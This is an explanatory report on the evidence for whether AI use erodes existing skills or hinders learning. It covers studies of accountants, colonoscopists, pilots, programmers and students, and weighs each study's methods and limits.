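Ability also depends on rules. A well-trained inspector can do little if a system's maker won't let her examine it, and an educated public can't vote on a company's decisions. In Venice, Mattarella made citizens' awareness, and therefore their freedom, one of the aims of governing technology. At the Lateran, he treated ability as a requirement for governing it. These positions are compatible because people who understand AI can press for better rules, which can in turn help them learn more about it.

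One could object that rules need only a small number of able people. Countries regulate medicines with a few thousand specialists, and patients take tablets without knowing any pharmacology. This is a good objection to his 99% complaint, because writing and enforcing AI law does not require most of the population to understand programming. It is weaker against the Lateran warning, because a regulator can test a tablet once and approve millions of identical copies, but an AI system gives a different answer to each question, and often only the person who asked can check it.

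### Is Mattarella for or against AI?

Mattarella supports AI but objects to how a few companies control it. In Venice he called it a "fascinating instrument" that can raise productivity, improve public services and free up time. He rejected any "demonisation of change" and said the purpose of governing it was to bring out its "immense positive effects". None of his statements here asks for a ban or a pause.

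Mattarella's support for AI comes with conditions that, by his own account, the world does not yet meet: companies escape the rules, governments have lost authority and most people are passive users. In Venice he asked institutions to catch up quickly, though the same concerns could reasonably lead someone to conclude that AI should wait for institutions. He also did not ask for a slowdown in his published remarks of 14 and 15 September, although by then the heads of leading AI companies were calling for one.

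## Do people lose skills they already have when AI does the work?

Trained people can lose a skill when a machine does the work for them. This happened to accountants at a firm in northern Europe, and there is fair evidence that it happens to airline pilots. The evidence about AI is weaker. In the best-known study, a few months after experienced Polish doctors started using AI, they found precancerous growths in fewer patients than before when they worked without it. But AI may not have been the cause, and studies in Norway and Japan found no such decline.

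### How a skill fades

Most skills need practice. When a machine takes over a task, people stop practising it and their ability declines, but the results stay good because the machine produces them. The decline shows only when the machine is unavailable or makes a mistake that its user would once have caught.

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) traces this process at an accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees. In 2008 the firm adopted a program that did the calculations for managing clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. The work is difficult because the country's accounting and tax rules treat the falling value of these assets differently, and the differences build up over the years. After seven years the firm dropped the program to simplify its computer systems. The accountants had forgotten how to do the work by hand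 and had to relearn it on the job.

While they had the program, the accountants paid less attention to the steps of the calculation, to tax law and to the finished reports. One of them recalled checking the reports only roughly and mostly trusting them. This inattention tends to get worse by itself, because an accountant who no longer follows the calculation is less able to check the result and has more reason to trust the program. According to Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, workers and managers may not notice that a skill is being lost.

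The researchers relied on interviews with 16 people and had no test of the accountants' skill from before 2008. Some of the trouble may have come from the less automated system that replaced the program. But the staff were experienced, and they struggled with a task that an official of the national accounting association said every accountant should in principle be able to handle. Their team leader said that "our skills had eroded". This is a convincing case of lost skill, although the program was a specialised accounting tool much older than today's chatbots.

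### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI programs can now mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who use such a program perform when it is switched off.

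Four Polish centres introduced the program at the end of 2021 as part of a larger trial, which switched it on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before the program was introduced and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre afterwards, to give the doctors time to get used to the program. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, and they had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

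| Period | AI during the examination | Examinations | Patients with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | no | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After AI arrived | no | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| After AI arrived | yes | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

Without AI, the doctors went from finding adenomas in about 28 of every hundred patients to finding them in about 22, a drop of roughly a fifth. The statistical margin for that six-patient drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 patients. Most adenomas never become cancerous, so this does not mean six missed cancers, but doctors remove adenomas because they cannot be sure which ones will.

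The study cannot establish that AI caused the drop, because it had no comparison group of doctors who continued without AI over the same winter. Other changes could have caused it. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Busier doctors may also have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel.

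The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex. But they could adjust only for what the centres had recorded, which for 37% of patients did not include the reason for the examination.

The last row of the table is another reason for doubt. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients (25.3%) than before it was introduced (28.4%). If the program helps and the patients were similar, that figure should have gone up. Budzyń and colleagues take the numbers as a sign that earlier trials exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already got worse. A simpler explanation is that adenomas were less common among patients in the second period. The difference could be chance, though, so it is weak evidence.

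Chance may also have inflated the main result. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, as one would expect if that rate was partly luck. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell only from 25.2% to 22.4%. By simple arithmetic, the five women account for about two-thirds of the shortfall.

Some of the published criticism is less persuasive. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which calls the study a "contested first signal", lists the objection that other measures did not fall significantly. One of these, the average number of adenomas found per examination, fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That is a drop of a fifth, as in the main result, and it missed statistical significance only because the counts vary so much between patients. The other, the number of advanced adenomas, stayed flat, which is a better objection.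 But advanced growths tend to be larger, and a slightly less attentive doctor would probably miss the small ones first.

Even if AI did cause the drop, it is doubtful that the doctors had lost a skill, because they had hardly lost any practice. They did 648 examinations without AI in the second period, against 795 in the first. An ability built up over 28 years also doesn't usually disappear in three months. That is a short time, although Budzyń and Romańczyk referred to "long-term AI use" in comments carried by The Hospitalist. Their paper suggests that the doctors became less motivated, focused and responsible when they worked without the program, which would mean they were making less effort rather than losing skill.

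### Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial tested more directly for a lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori was also an author of the Polish study, so the different results don't simply reflect a disagreement between opposing groups of researchers.

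The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% after they stopped. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group from before using AI to after. Three of the experienced doctors got worse and three got better.

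Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after AI was no longer available, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. A decline that lasts only while doctors have access to the tool would fit both sets of results. It would also fit the idea that the Polish doctors were paying less attention rather than forgetting how to look.

The trial does not rule out a real loss, however. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors allows a fall of about five patients per hundred, close to the Polish figure. The less experienced doctors were gaining experience throughout the trial, which could have hidden some harm from AI, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The program made no measurable difference to the experienced doctors while they had it, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose any skill.

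*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) followed doctors at one Japanese hospital for three years. The hospital put AI in half of its examination rooms, and the researchers compared 2,356 examinations that used AI with 2,356 similar ones that didn't. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved, even in the rooms without AI, and the others stayed about the same.

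Three years is a much better length of time for studying skill, but people who had developed the AI system took part in the research, as the accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, acknowledges. The editorial also mistakenly describes the Polish drop as greatest among less experienced doctors, when all 19 were experienced. The Japanese doctors, like the Polish ones, regularly practiced without AI, so their results offer little reassurance about a hospital that always leaves the program on.

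There is almost no direct evidence from the rest of medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, looked for direct evidence that clinicians perform worse without AI after getting used to it, and found only the Polish study. Taken together, the colonoscopy results suggest that experienced doctors who still regularly work without AI probably keep most of their skill, though they may be less careful during periods when they also use it regularly.

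### Programmers, recruiters and call centres

Outside medicine, few researchers have measured skilled workers' abilities before they adopt AI and again after it is taken away. The closest thing to a natural experiment was Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in the spring of 2023. According to *Beyond Code* (2025), an earlier study of Italian users found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of their output when they lost access, although they closed fewer issues (reported problems for programmers to work through). Less experienced users improved. But ChatGPT had been public for only about four months, so this shows at most that people keep a skill after a few months of using a new tool.

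*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), a study of 5,172 customer support agents, is more encouraging. An AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average, and the less skilled agents benefited most. When the software broke down, agents still worked faster than they had before they ever used it, so they had evidently learned from its suggestions. The most skilled agents had less to learn, and the quality of their work fell slightly while they were using the assistant, but they may have accepted suggestions worse than their own ideas rather than lost skill.

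*Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) describes a study by Sankaranarayanan in which people who had built software with unrestricted help from AI later failed 77% of the time when they had to maintain it alone, compared with 39% for people whose use of AI had been more structured. This is a serious problem for anyone who has to repair the software. But it is weak evidence of lost skill, because both groups had used AI and the first may never have understood the program, which can make maintenance hard even for a skilled programmer.

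In interviews for *Resume-ing Control* (2026), many recruiters said they were reluctant to do tasks by hand after using AI, or found it difficult, and some junior recruiters feared they could no longer do parts of the job without it. For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), office workers kept diaries during four days without AI chatbots, and gaps appeared in how they worked. These self-reports need to be checked against tests of performance, because people who are reluctant to work without a tool, or feel lost without it, may still have the skill and cope well after a day or two.

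### Writing, satellite navigation and the autopilot

The worry is at least as old as Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which a king fears that writing will weaken memory. He was probably right, since few people today can recite an epic poem, as reciters in societies without writing learned to do. But the loss has mattered little, because a book is cheap, its contents stay the same, and it is usually there when its owner wants it.

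The king also complained that people would read a great deal without being taught and would seem wise when they were not. This applies better to AI than to writing, since someone can now hand in a competent report on a subject without having read about it. Socrates objected that a reader who questions a text only gets the same words back. AI largely avoids this problem because it can answer questions, which makes it a better teacher than a written text but also easier to depend on.

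Satellite navigation has probably weakened people's sense of direction. The neuroscientists Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested the spatial memory of 50 drivers and retested 13 of them three years later. Those who had used satellite navigation more in the meantime had declined more steeply. That is a very small group, and drivers whose sense of direction was already failing might have used the device more for that reason, although the researchers found no sign that this explained the result. Even if the loss is real, most drivers can live with it, because when the signal fails they may be late but can stop and ask for directions.

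*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) summarises research on pilots. In simulator tests, Casner and colleagues found in 2014 that pilots who relied on automation retained their ability to control the aircraft better than the mental skills needed to fly by hand, such as keeping track of their position. Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 randomly chosen airline pilots in 2016 and found that recent practice predicted the quality of a manual approach better than total flying experience did. This too is a correlation, since pilots who often fly by hand may differ in other ways, but the pattern agrees with wider research showing that unused mental skills fade faster than physical ones.

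This loss sometimes matters a great deal. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. One accident cannot show how common the problem is, and automation has helped make flying much safer overall. But autopilots tend to disconnect when something has gone wrong, so pilots who rarely fly by hand may have to do so in the hardest conditions. In 2013 American regulators began encouraging airlines to give pilots more manual flying. Three years later a government auditor found that the regulators lacked a good way to tell how often pilots flew manually.

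### When a lost skill does not matter

Many people would answer Mattarella, often correctly, that losing a skill is harmless if the tool is reliable and always available, and if people spend the time they save on something better. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, who take skill loss very seriously, see no problem when a technology makes a skill truly obsolete, as when typing replaces handwriting. Keeping up an old skill takes time that could go into learning a new one. When the Science Media Centre, which gathers experts' comments for journalists, asked for reactions to the Polish study, one expert summed up this side of the argument as "who cares if more cancer is identified". The same expert countered that a biased AI system could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervised it.

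Reliability on average is therefore not enough, because people also need to notice when the tool has failed. The owner of a dead calculator sees a blank screen and finds another. But if a detection program misses an adenoma, nothing appears on the screen, and a doctor who has stopped looking closely has no reason to suspect anything. The old skill cannot be obsolete in such work, because people need it to notice the failure.

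People can also lose access to a tool that still works. The firm decided to stop paying for its extra accounting system, and Italian users lost ChatGPT because of a legal dispute. Anyone who relies on a tool to do a job for which they remain responsible also depends on its supplier, their employer and the law.

A better tool can make a failure worse. Gan and Gan model an organisation whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker. When the checker is very good, extra practice by staff adds little to the number of errors caught, so the organisation cuts back on it. In their example, which uses invented numbers, a better checker raises the share of errors caught from 86.8% to 99.3% while it works. When the checker first fails, staff who had the better one catch only 21.5% of errors, while those who had the poorer one catch 75%. Although the numbers are invented, the incentive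 to cut back on practice is realistic.

The example also shows that the case for letting a skill go can be strong. If those rates held throughout, the better checker would catch more errors overall as long as it worked more than about 81% of the time, and most commercial software works far more of the time than that. The organisation in the model foresees the loss of skill and accepts it because this is cheaper, so a firm can lose a skill through sensible budgeting rather than laziness.

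The average is the wrong measure, however, when a single failure can cost lives. Retraining people after the failure takes too long. Gan and Gan calculate that if a tenth of a skill fades in each period and new training takes four periods to have an effect, an organisation must start with 37% more skill than it needs, or it will fall short before the training takes effect.

AI does not always save time. The accountants' team leader was glad that the program would free his staff for other things, and it probably did. But a doctor who uses a detection program still carries out the whole colonoscopy, and the program adds a fraction of a minute, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review published in September 2026. The program's benefit therefore has to come from finding more disease. According to the same review, no randomised trial (an experiment that assigns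 patients to groups by chance) has yet shown that these programs reduce bowel cancer or deaths from it, so it is too early to say that this benefit outweighs even a small loss of skill.

In a few dangerous jobs, regulators require people to maintain their skills however capable the automation is. An American airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter, and anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to duty. Hospitals could copy this cheaply by switching their detection programs off on certain days. But the Polish centres were already doing that, so if their doctors really did become less attentive, hospitals would also have to measure doctors' performance on those days and tell them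 the results.

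## Do students learn less when they use AI?

Students tend to learn less when AI gives them the answers, and they may not notice, because their work looks better while they have help. In the most informative experiment, Turkish pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot later scored 17% lower on a test than pupils who had practised without AI. Pupils whose chatbot gave hints avoided most of this harm but showed no clear benefit. But students in the United States and Nigeria learned more with AI, in lessons that their teachers had planned around it.

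### Performance is not learning

A pupil who gets nine out of ten exercises right with a chatbot's help may not have learned to do them without it. Her homework can improve while she learns less, because the chatbot may remove difficulties that make practice unpleasant but also make it effective. The psychologist Robert Bjork called these "desirable difficulties". For example, recalling a formula is slower than looking it up, but it fixes the formula in memory better.

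Studies that measure only the work people produce with AI therefore cannot show whether people learned. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) mentions two earlier studies that took the tool away. In one, AI improved people's Facebook posts and performance reviews, but the improvement disappeared when they next wrote alone. In the other, consultants without technical training could do data science with AI but not after they lost access to it, and the researchers compared the AI to an exoskeleton.

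Someone who takes off an exoskeleton is no weaker than before, so neither result shows that using AI kept people from developing skill. Showing that would require a comparison group who practised without AI.

### From practice to exam in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) included such a group. The final version appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. The experiment took place in the autumn of 2023 at a large Turkish high school, with nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised, and then they put everything away and took a test on similar problems.

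The groups differed only in how they practised. One group had its books and notes. A second also had an ordinary chat program running GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, the third had the same model with instructions to guide pupils with hints and not give the answer, and with advice from their teachers built in.

An invented problem shows how the three kinds of practice could lead to different results. A bag holds five red balls and three blue ones, and a pupil draws two without putting the first back. What is the chance that both are red?

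The pupil with books multiplies 5/8 by 5/8. Her answer doesn't match the pattern in her notes, and after some searching she sees that one red ball is already gone by the second draw. She changes the second fraction to 4/7 and gets 5/14. The pupil with the ordinary chatbot types in the question and copies down the answer, 5/14. The pupil with the tutoring version makes the same mistake as the first, but the program asks him how many balls are left in the bag, and he corrects the fraction himself.

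In the test, the pupils have to find the probability of drawing two blue balls from a bag of four red and six blue. The first pupil remembers her mistake and multiplies 6/10 by 5/9, which gives 1/3. The second never found out he would make that mistake, so he makes it now and multiplies 6/10 by 6/10. The third probably gets it right, even without anyone there to ask him about the bag.

The real pupils' average marks followed this pattern. The table sets the marks of the group without AI at 100.

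| Group | Practice, with any help allowed | Test, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 148 | 83 |
| Tutoring version | 227 | about 100 |

The 17% drop is relative to the marks of pupils who didn't use AI. If they had averaged 60 out of 100, those with the ordinary chatbot would have averaged about 50, which is a large difference after such short practice. Bastani and colleagues think that pupils used the chatbot as a "crutch". They also found that these pupils did not believe they had learned less, and that pupils with the tutoring version wrongly believed they had done better in the test. Pupils who misjudge their progress in this way have no reason to change how they study.

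KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils using the tutoring version, which is often presented as the solution, got more than twice as much right in practice as pupils who worked alone, but only matched them on the test. One possible reason is that even a good hint shows pupils where to look, and working that out is often the hardest step.

Wrong answers may also explain some of the harm. The ordinary chatbot solved only about half of these problems correctly, while the researchers had given the tutoring version the right solutions. The two programs therefore differed in accuracy as well as teaching style, and some pupils may have learned faulty methods from the ordinary one. Today's models rarely fail at school mathematics, which removes this problem but makes copying more rewarding.

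The experiment also covered only about 15% of the material, in one school, and the tests came straight after practice. It cannot show what happens over a year. The losses might accumulate, or pupils might learn from a few bad marks that copying does not help them.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports similar harm in a newer experiment with a simpler task. Researchers gave 354 people fraction problems and let 191 of them, chosen at random, use an AI assistant that would give a solution if they typed "answer?". They then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. People who had used the assistant did worse and gave up more readily, although there was no penalty for wrong answers. Some may have been annoyed at losing the assistant, so part of the effect could be a temporary loss of motivation.

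### Programmers learning a new tool

Adults also have to learn at work, often under pressure to finish a job. Shen and Tamkin studied this with 52 programmers, mostly freelance or professional developers, who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code that helps a program do several things at once. Each programmer had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio and could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

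The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, which employs Tamkin and supported the research. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either gap is large, and the average programmer without AI outscored roughly three-quarters of those who had it. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

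The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors, typically three compared with one for those using AI, and had to fix them alone. Some of those errors appear only when a programmer has misunderstood how Trio works, so fixing one teaches something that getting a correct program from an assistant does not. The gap matters for Mattarella's last clause because people who supervise AI need to find faults.

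More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, and the gap appeared among them as well as among people with less experience. Despite their general expertise, they had failed to gain a new skill, though they had not lost their old ones.

Shen and Tamkin then watched recordings of how people had used the assistant and sorted them into six groups.

| What the programmer did | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
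|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix the errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 22 | 65% |

Nobody assigned the programmers to these groups, so the results don't show that anyone can use AI and still learn by asking the right questions. Programmers who are curious, or who already understand the general idea, may be the ones who ask about concepts, and they might have scored well anyway. The best-scoring group had only two people. The seven who asked only about concepts did about as well as the programmers without AI. This resembles the Turkish result, where careful use avoided the loss without producing a gain.

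The experiment also encouraged haste. Shen and Tamkin paid participants a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as they could, and few had any reason to care about Trio afterwards. An employee who expects to use the library for years would probably read more carefully. On the other hand, the assistant in the experiment only answered questions in a chat window. Programmers now often use AI agents that write, run and repair the code themselves, which leaves the person even less to work through. Several participants in the AI group later said they wished they had paid more attention, and one described feeling "lazy".

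### The essay study and its brain scans

The study that received the most publicity is much weaker. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) used electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) to record the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. Over three sessions, 18 wrote with ChatGPT, 18 with a search engine and 18 without tools. Eighteen of the participants returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without tools and those who had written without tools used ChatGPT.

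The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connections between brain regions, had trouble quoting from essays they had just written, and felt less ownership of them. Some of these effects persisted when they wrote unaided. Kosmyna and colleagues, who work mainly at the MIT Media Lab, called the result "cognitive debt". *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) traces the debt metaphor to 1992, when Cunningham compared releasing immature software code to taking on a debt that slows later work.

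Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, first object that the study was too small. They calculate that it needed about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. That is a demanding standard, but even the more usual 80% would require about 100. The fourth session, on which the claim of a lasting effect depends, had far fewer.

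Their criticism of the brain measurements is more serious. The researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes, and with so many tests, dozens will look significant by chance unless the analysis corrects for it. Stanković and colleagues could not tell how consistently the researchers had made this correction. The researchers also counted the connections that were stronger in one group than in another, which is a poor measure of how active either group's brains were overall. Weaker connectivity may also reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation rather than damage. Copying out a recipe, for example, probably uses less of the brain than inventing one.

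Participants' trouble quoting their essays does not depend on the EEG, and it is the more believable finding. People remember sentences they have composed better than sentences they have pasted. But reciting a line is a poor test of whether someone has learned to argue, and the paper gives opposite quoting results for the fourth session in two places. People who used a search engine quoted about as well as those who used no tool. The study fits the view that people engage less with an essay when ChatGPT writes much of it. It gives little evidence that they became worse writers, and none that their brains deteriorated.

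### Trials in which AI helped

Students at Harvard learned about twice as much physics with an AI tutor as in class, according to Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024). Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller, who teach physics there, built the tutor on a chatbot and tested it in the autumn of 2023 with 194 students on Kestin's course for life scientists. Each student studied one topic with the tutor and another in class, with a test before and after.

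Kestin's class was a good one, in which students work on problems together and get feedback before he explains the answer, instead of listening to a traditional lecture. He gave the tutor the same problems and the feedback notes he had prepared for class, and told it to encourage students to try for themselves before it revealed anything, KQED reports.

But the two trials had different comparison groups. The Turkish pupils without AI practised alone at their own speed, while the Harvard students without the tutor were in a class with many others. Students who get lost in class may stay lost, whereas at home they can ask the tutor the same question repeatedly without embarrassment. So part of the gain probably came from individual attention, which human tutors also provide, at a much higher price. The Harvard trial was also short, its students were unusually able, and the person who built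 the tutor taught the course.

The World Bank's trial in Nigeria involved pupils with far fewer advantages. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated an after-school English programme at nine state schools in Benin City. Pupils aged about 15 worked in pairs in a computer lab twice a week for six weeks, using Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that ran on GPT-4. Teachers supplied an opening prompt on a curriculum topic, walked round to keep the pairs on task, and ended each session with a discussion.

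The pupils then took a pencil-and-paper test without AI. Those who had won a place in the programme by lottery scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than those who had not, enough to move an average pupil ahead of about nine more classmates in every hundred. They also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher in the ordinary school exam, which covered the whole year's English. The second result is more impressive because nobody had written that exam with the programme in mind.

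However, the pupils who lost the lottery got no extra lessons. The winners could attend up to 18 hours of additional English with a teacher in the room, and some of them would have improved using a grammar book instead of AI. De Simone and colleagues reply that extra teaching in large groups usually achieves very little, so time alone is unlikely to explain the gain. This is reasonable, but they also recommend a future trial that gives some pupils tutoring without AI, which would show how much of the gain comes from the extra teaching.

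Many pupils also missed the final test. Of the 657 pupils who won a place, 422 took it, compared with 337 of the 671 who did not win one. If the weaker winners stayed away, the programme would look more effective than it was. The effect remained after two statistical corrections for this. But when the researchers left out the largest school, the gain in the total score, which also covered computer skills and knowledge of AI, fell from 0.31 to 0.16 standard deviations and could have been chance.

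De Simone and colleagues equate the six-week gain to one and a half to two years of normal schooling. That comparison reflects how slowly pupils progress in Nigerian schools as much as it reflects the chatbot's effect. Their projection that a full year would bring gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations assumes that later hours help as much as earlier ones, which is true of few educational programmes.

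AI can also help pupils by assisting a human tutor. In a trial by Google and Eedi Labs with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15, an AI system drafted replies to pupils' mathematics questions, and a human tutor approved or edited each one before sending it. According to Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes*, it was one of two randomised trials in which AI improved results in live chat tutoring. In an earlier American trial that De Simone and colleagues cite, pupils were four percentage points more likely to master a topic if their tutor had an AI adviser. The pupils in that trial never dealt with the AI themselves, so they could not ask it for answers.

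*Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, a review of surgical training on simulators, combined four studies with 268 participants and found that trainees with AI tutors did slightly better than those with expert instructors. The review rates the certainty of this evidence as low. But the result makes sense, since the AI comments on practice that trainees have to carry out themselves.

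### Larger studies from 2026

Most of these experiments lasted weeks or less. *PAUSE* (2026) analyzes ten years of data, comprising 3.2 million exchanges between students and an adaptive tutor, a program that picks exercises to suit each student. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent far less time on the kinds of problems that AI could easily do for them, and they later remembered less of that material in supervised tests.

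This is probably the best evidence that the Turkish result extends to ordinary study. The students were doing their normal work, and the supervised tests came later, which neither Bastani nor Shen and Tamkin could offer. The evidence is weaker because nobody assigned students to use AI, and much else changed in those ten years, including the pandemic. But there is no obvious reason why a general decline in effort after the pandemic would specifically affect the problems that a chatbot can solve.

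FutureEd, a think tank at Georgetown University, reports on what appears to be the same research, a June 2026 working paper called *Faster Completion, Less Learning*. One of the researchers, Rismanchian, said he feared the same thing might be happening in writing and science. He may be right, though learning is harder to measure in writing than in mathematics, where everyone agrees which answers are correct.

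Teachers can rely on AI too. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers behind the Turkish experiment, has since followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils in a chain of private schools in Turkey. He and his colleagues again reach a critical conclusion in a draft entitled *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, also from June 2026. Sungu told FutureEd that teachers seemed to use AI to replace their own work on lesson plans and homework, "with very minimal interaction". Pupils could therefore learn less because of AI even if they never use it themselves.

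Reviews that pool many studies give limited guidance. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, looked for conditions under which AI helps students more or less. The subject, course length, type of task, choice of chatbot and model version made no reliable difference. The paper suggests that most teaching tasks did not need anything a newer model could add. But these categories are too coarse to distinguish a student who asked for explanations from one who asked for finished answers, if both took the same course and used the same chatbot.

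The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, distinguishes more clearly between general-purpose chatbots and teaching tools in its *Digital Education Outlook 2026*. It concludes that students with general-purpose chatbots produce better work than their classmates, but that this advantage disappears, and sometimes reverses, in exams without AI. It also concludes that tools built or used for teaching tend to bring lasting improvements. The experiments support the first conclusion well, but the second is a little too favourable, because the Turkish tutoring version didn't improve test results and the trials with clear gains compared AI with a class or with no extra lessons.

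### What separates harm from benefit

The difference in results depends mostly on which part of the work students still have to do. In the physics course and the Nigerian programme, AI gave explanations, feedback and questions, but students still had to attempt the work themselves. The Turkish pupils with the ordinary chatbot could skip the attempt. This explains why the same model, GPT-4, could help in Nigeria and do harm in Turkey.

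Trying first is valuable even when the attempt fails, because the student finds out what she does not know. An explanation then answers a question she already has. If she reads the explanation first, she may follow every line and wrongly conclude that she could solve the problem herself. Hints preserve some of the effort of trying if they come after an attempt and leave the next step to the student. A program that gives five hints in a row to anyone who keeps asking has more or less given the answer.

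Such safeguards work best under supervision, so a school that buys a well-designed tutor has solved only part of the problem. A teacher in a computer lab can see whether two pupils are discussing a paragraph or copying it. At home, a pupil who finds the school's tutor annoying can open an ordinary chatbot, which won't give her the tutor's hints.

A test without AI shows the teacher gaps that practice with AI has hidden, and it gives students who know it is coming a reason to practise properly. Frequent small tests would probably do more good than one final exam, because the Turkish pupils misjudged how much they had learned, and students who discover this early in the year can still change their habits. The OECD recommends that students build basic skills without AI, then use tools made for teaching, and only later use general-purpose chatbots. That order is sensible because students need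 some knowledge to judge an answer or even to ask a good question.

People can also learn without struggling, if they see good examples and have to do something with them. The customer support agents whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied learned from their AI assistant. They saw suggestions for similar problems day after day, and each time they had to decide whether to use them in a conversation with a real customer. Shen and Tamkin's programmers, by contrast, saw one or two solutions and could paste them in without reading them.

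Teachers had a similar argument about pocket calculators in the 1970s and 1980s, and the research was fairly reassuring. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside normal lessons generally kept or improved their pencil-and-paper skills. The exception was the fourth grade, where regular use seemed to hold back children of about nine who were still learning basic arithmetic. Aimee Ellington reviewed later studies in 2003 and also found no general loss of skill when pupils took tests without calculators. The lesson about timing applies quite well to AI, but the reassurance applies less well, because a calculator does only the arithmetic, while a chatbot can also work out what to calculate. A pupil who multiplies the wrong fractions on a calculator gets a wrong answer and still has to work out why.

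## Are people choosing to think and study less?

People often think less about a task when they trust AI to do it, and in short experiments, people who lost AI help gave up on problems sooner. There is much less evidence that people are choosing to study less. American students are leaving computer science, but more of them are studying health, and the total number of undergraduates has risen slightly. Many young mathematicians say AI has made them less motivated, apparently less because they want to avoid the work than because they expect it to count for less.

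### When workers check what AI gives them

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked 319 people who used AI at work at least weekly to describe tasks they had done with it. The 936 usable examples ranged from a nurse's pamphlet for new diabetes patients to a sales team's emails. For each example, participants said whether they had thought critically. They also rated, on a five-point scale, how confident they were that the AI could do the task and that they could do it themselves.

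They reported thinking critically in 59% of the examples. Each extra point of confidence in the AI was associated with about half the odds of critical thinking, which would lower a 60% chance to about 43%. Each extra point of confidence in themselves was associated with about 30% higher odds. General trust in AI made no measurable difference once the researchers accounted for confidence in it for the particular task.

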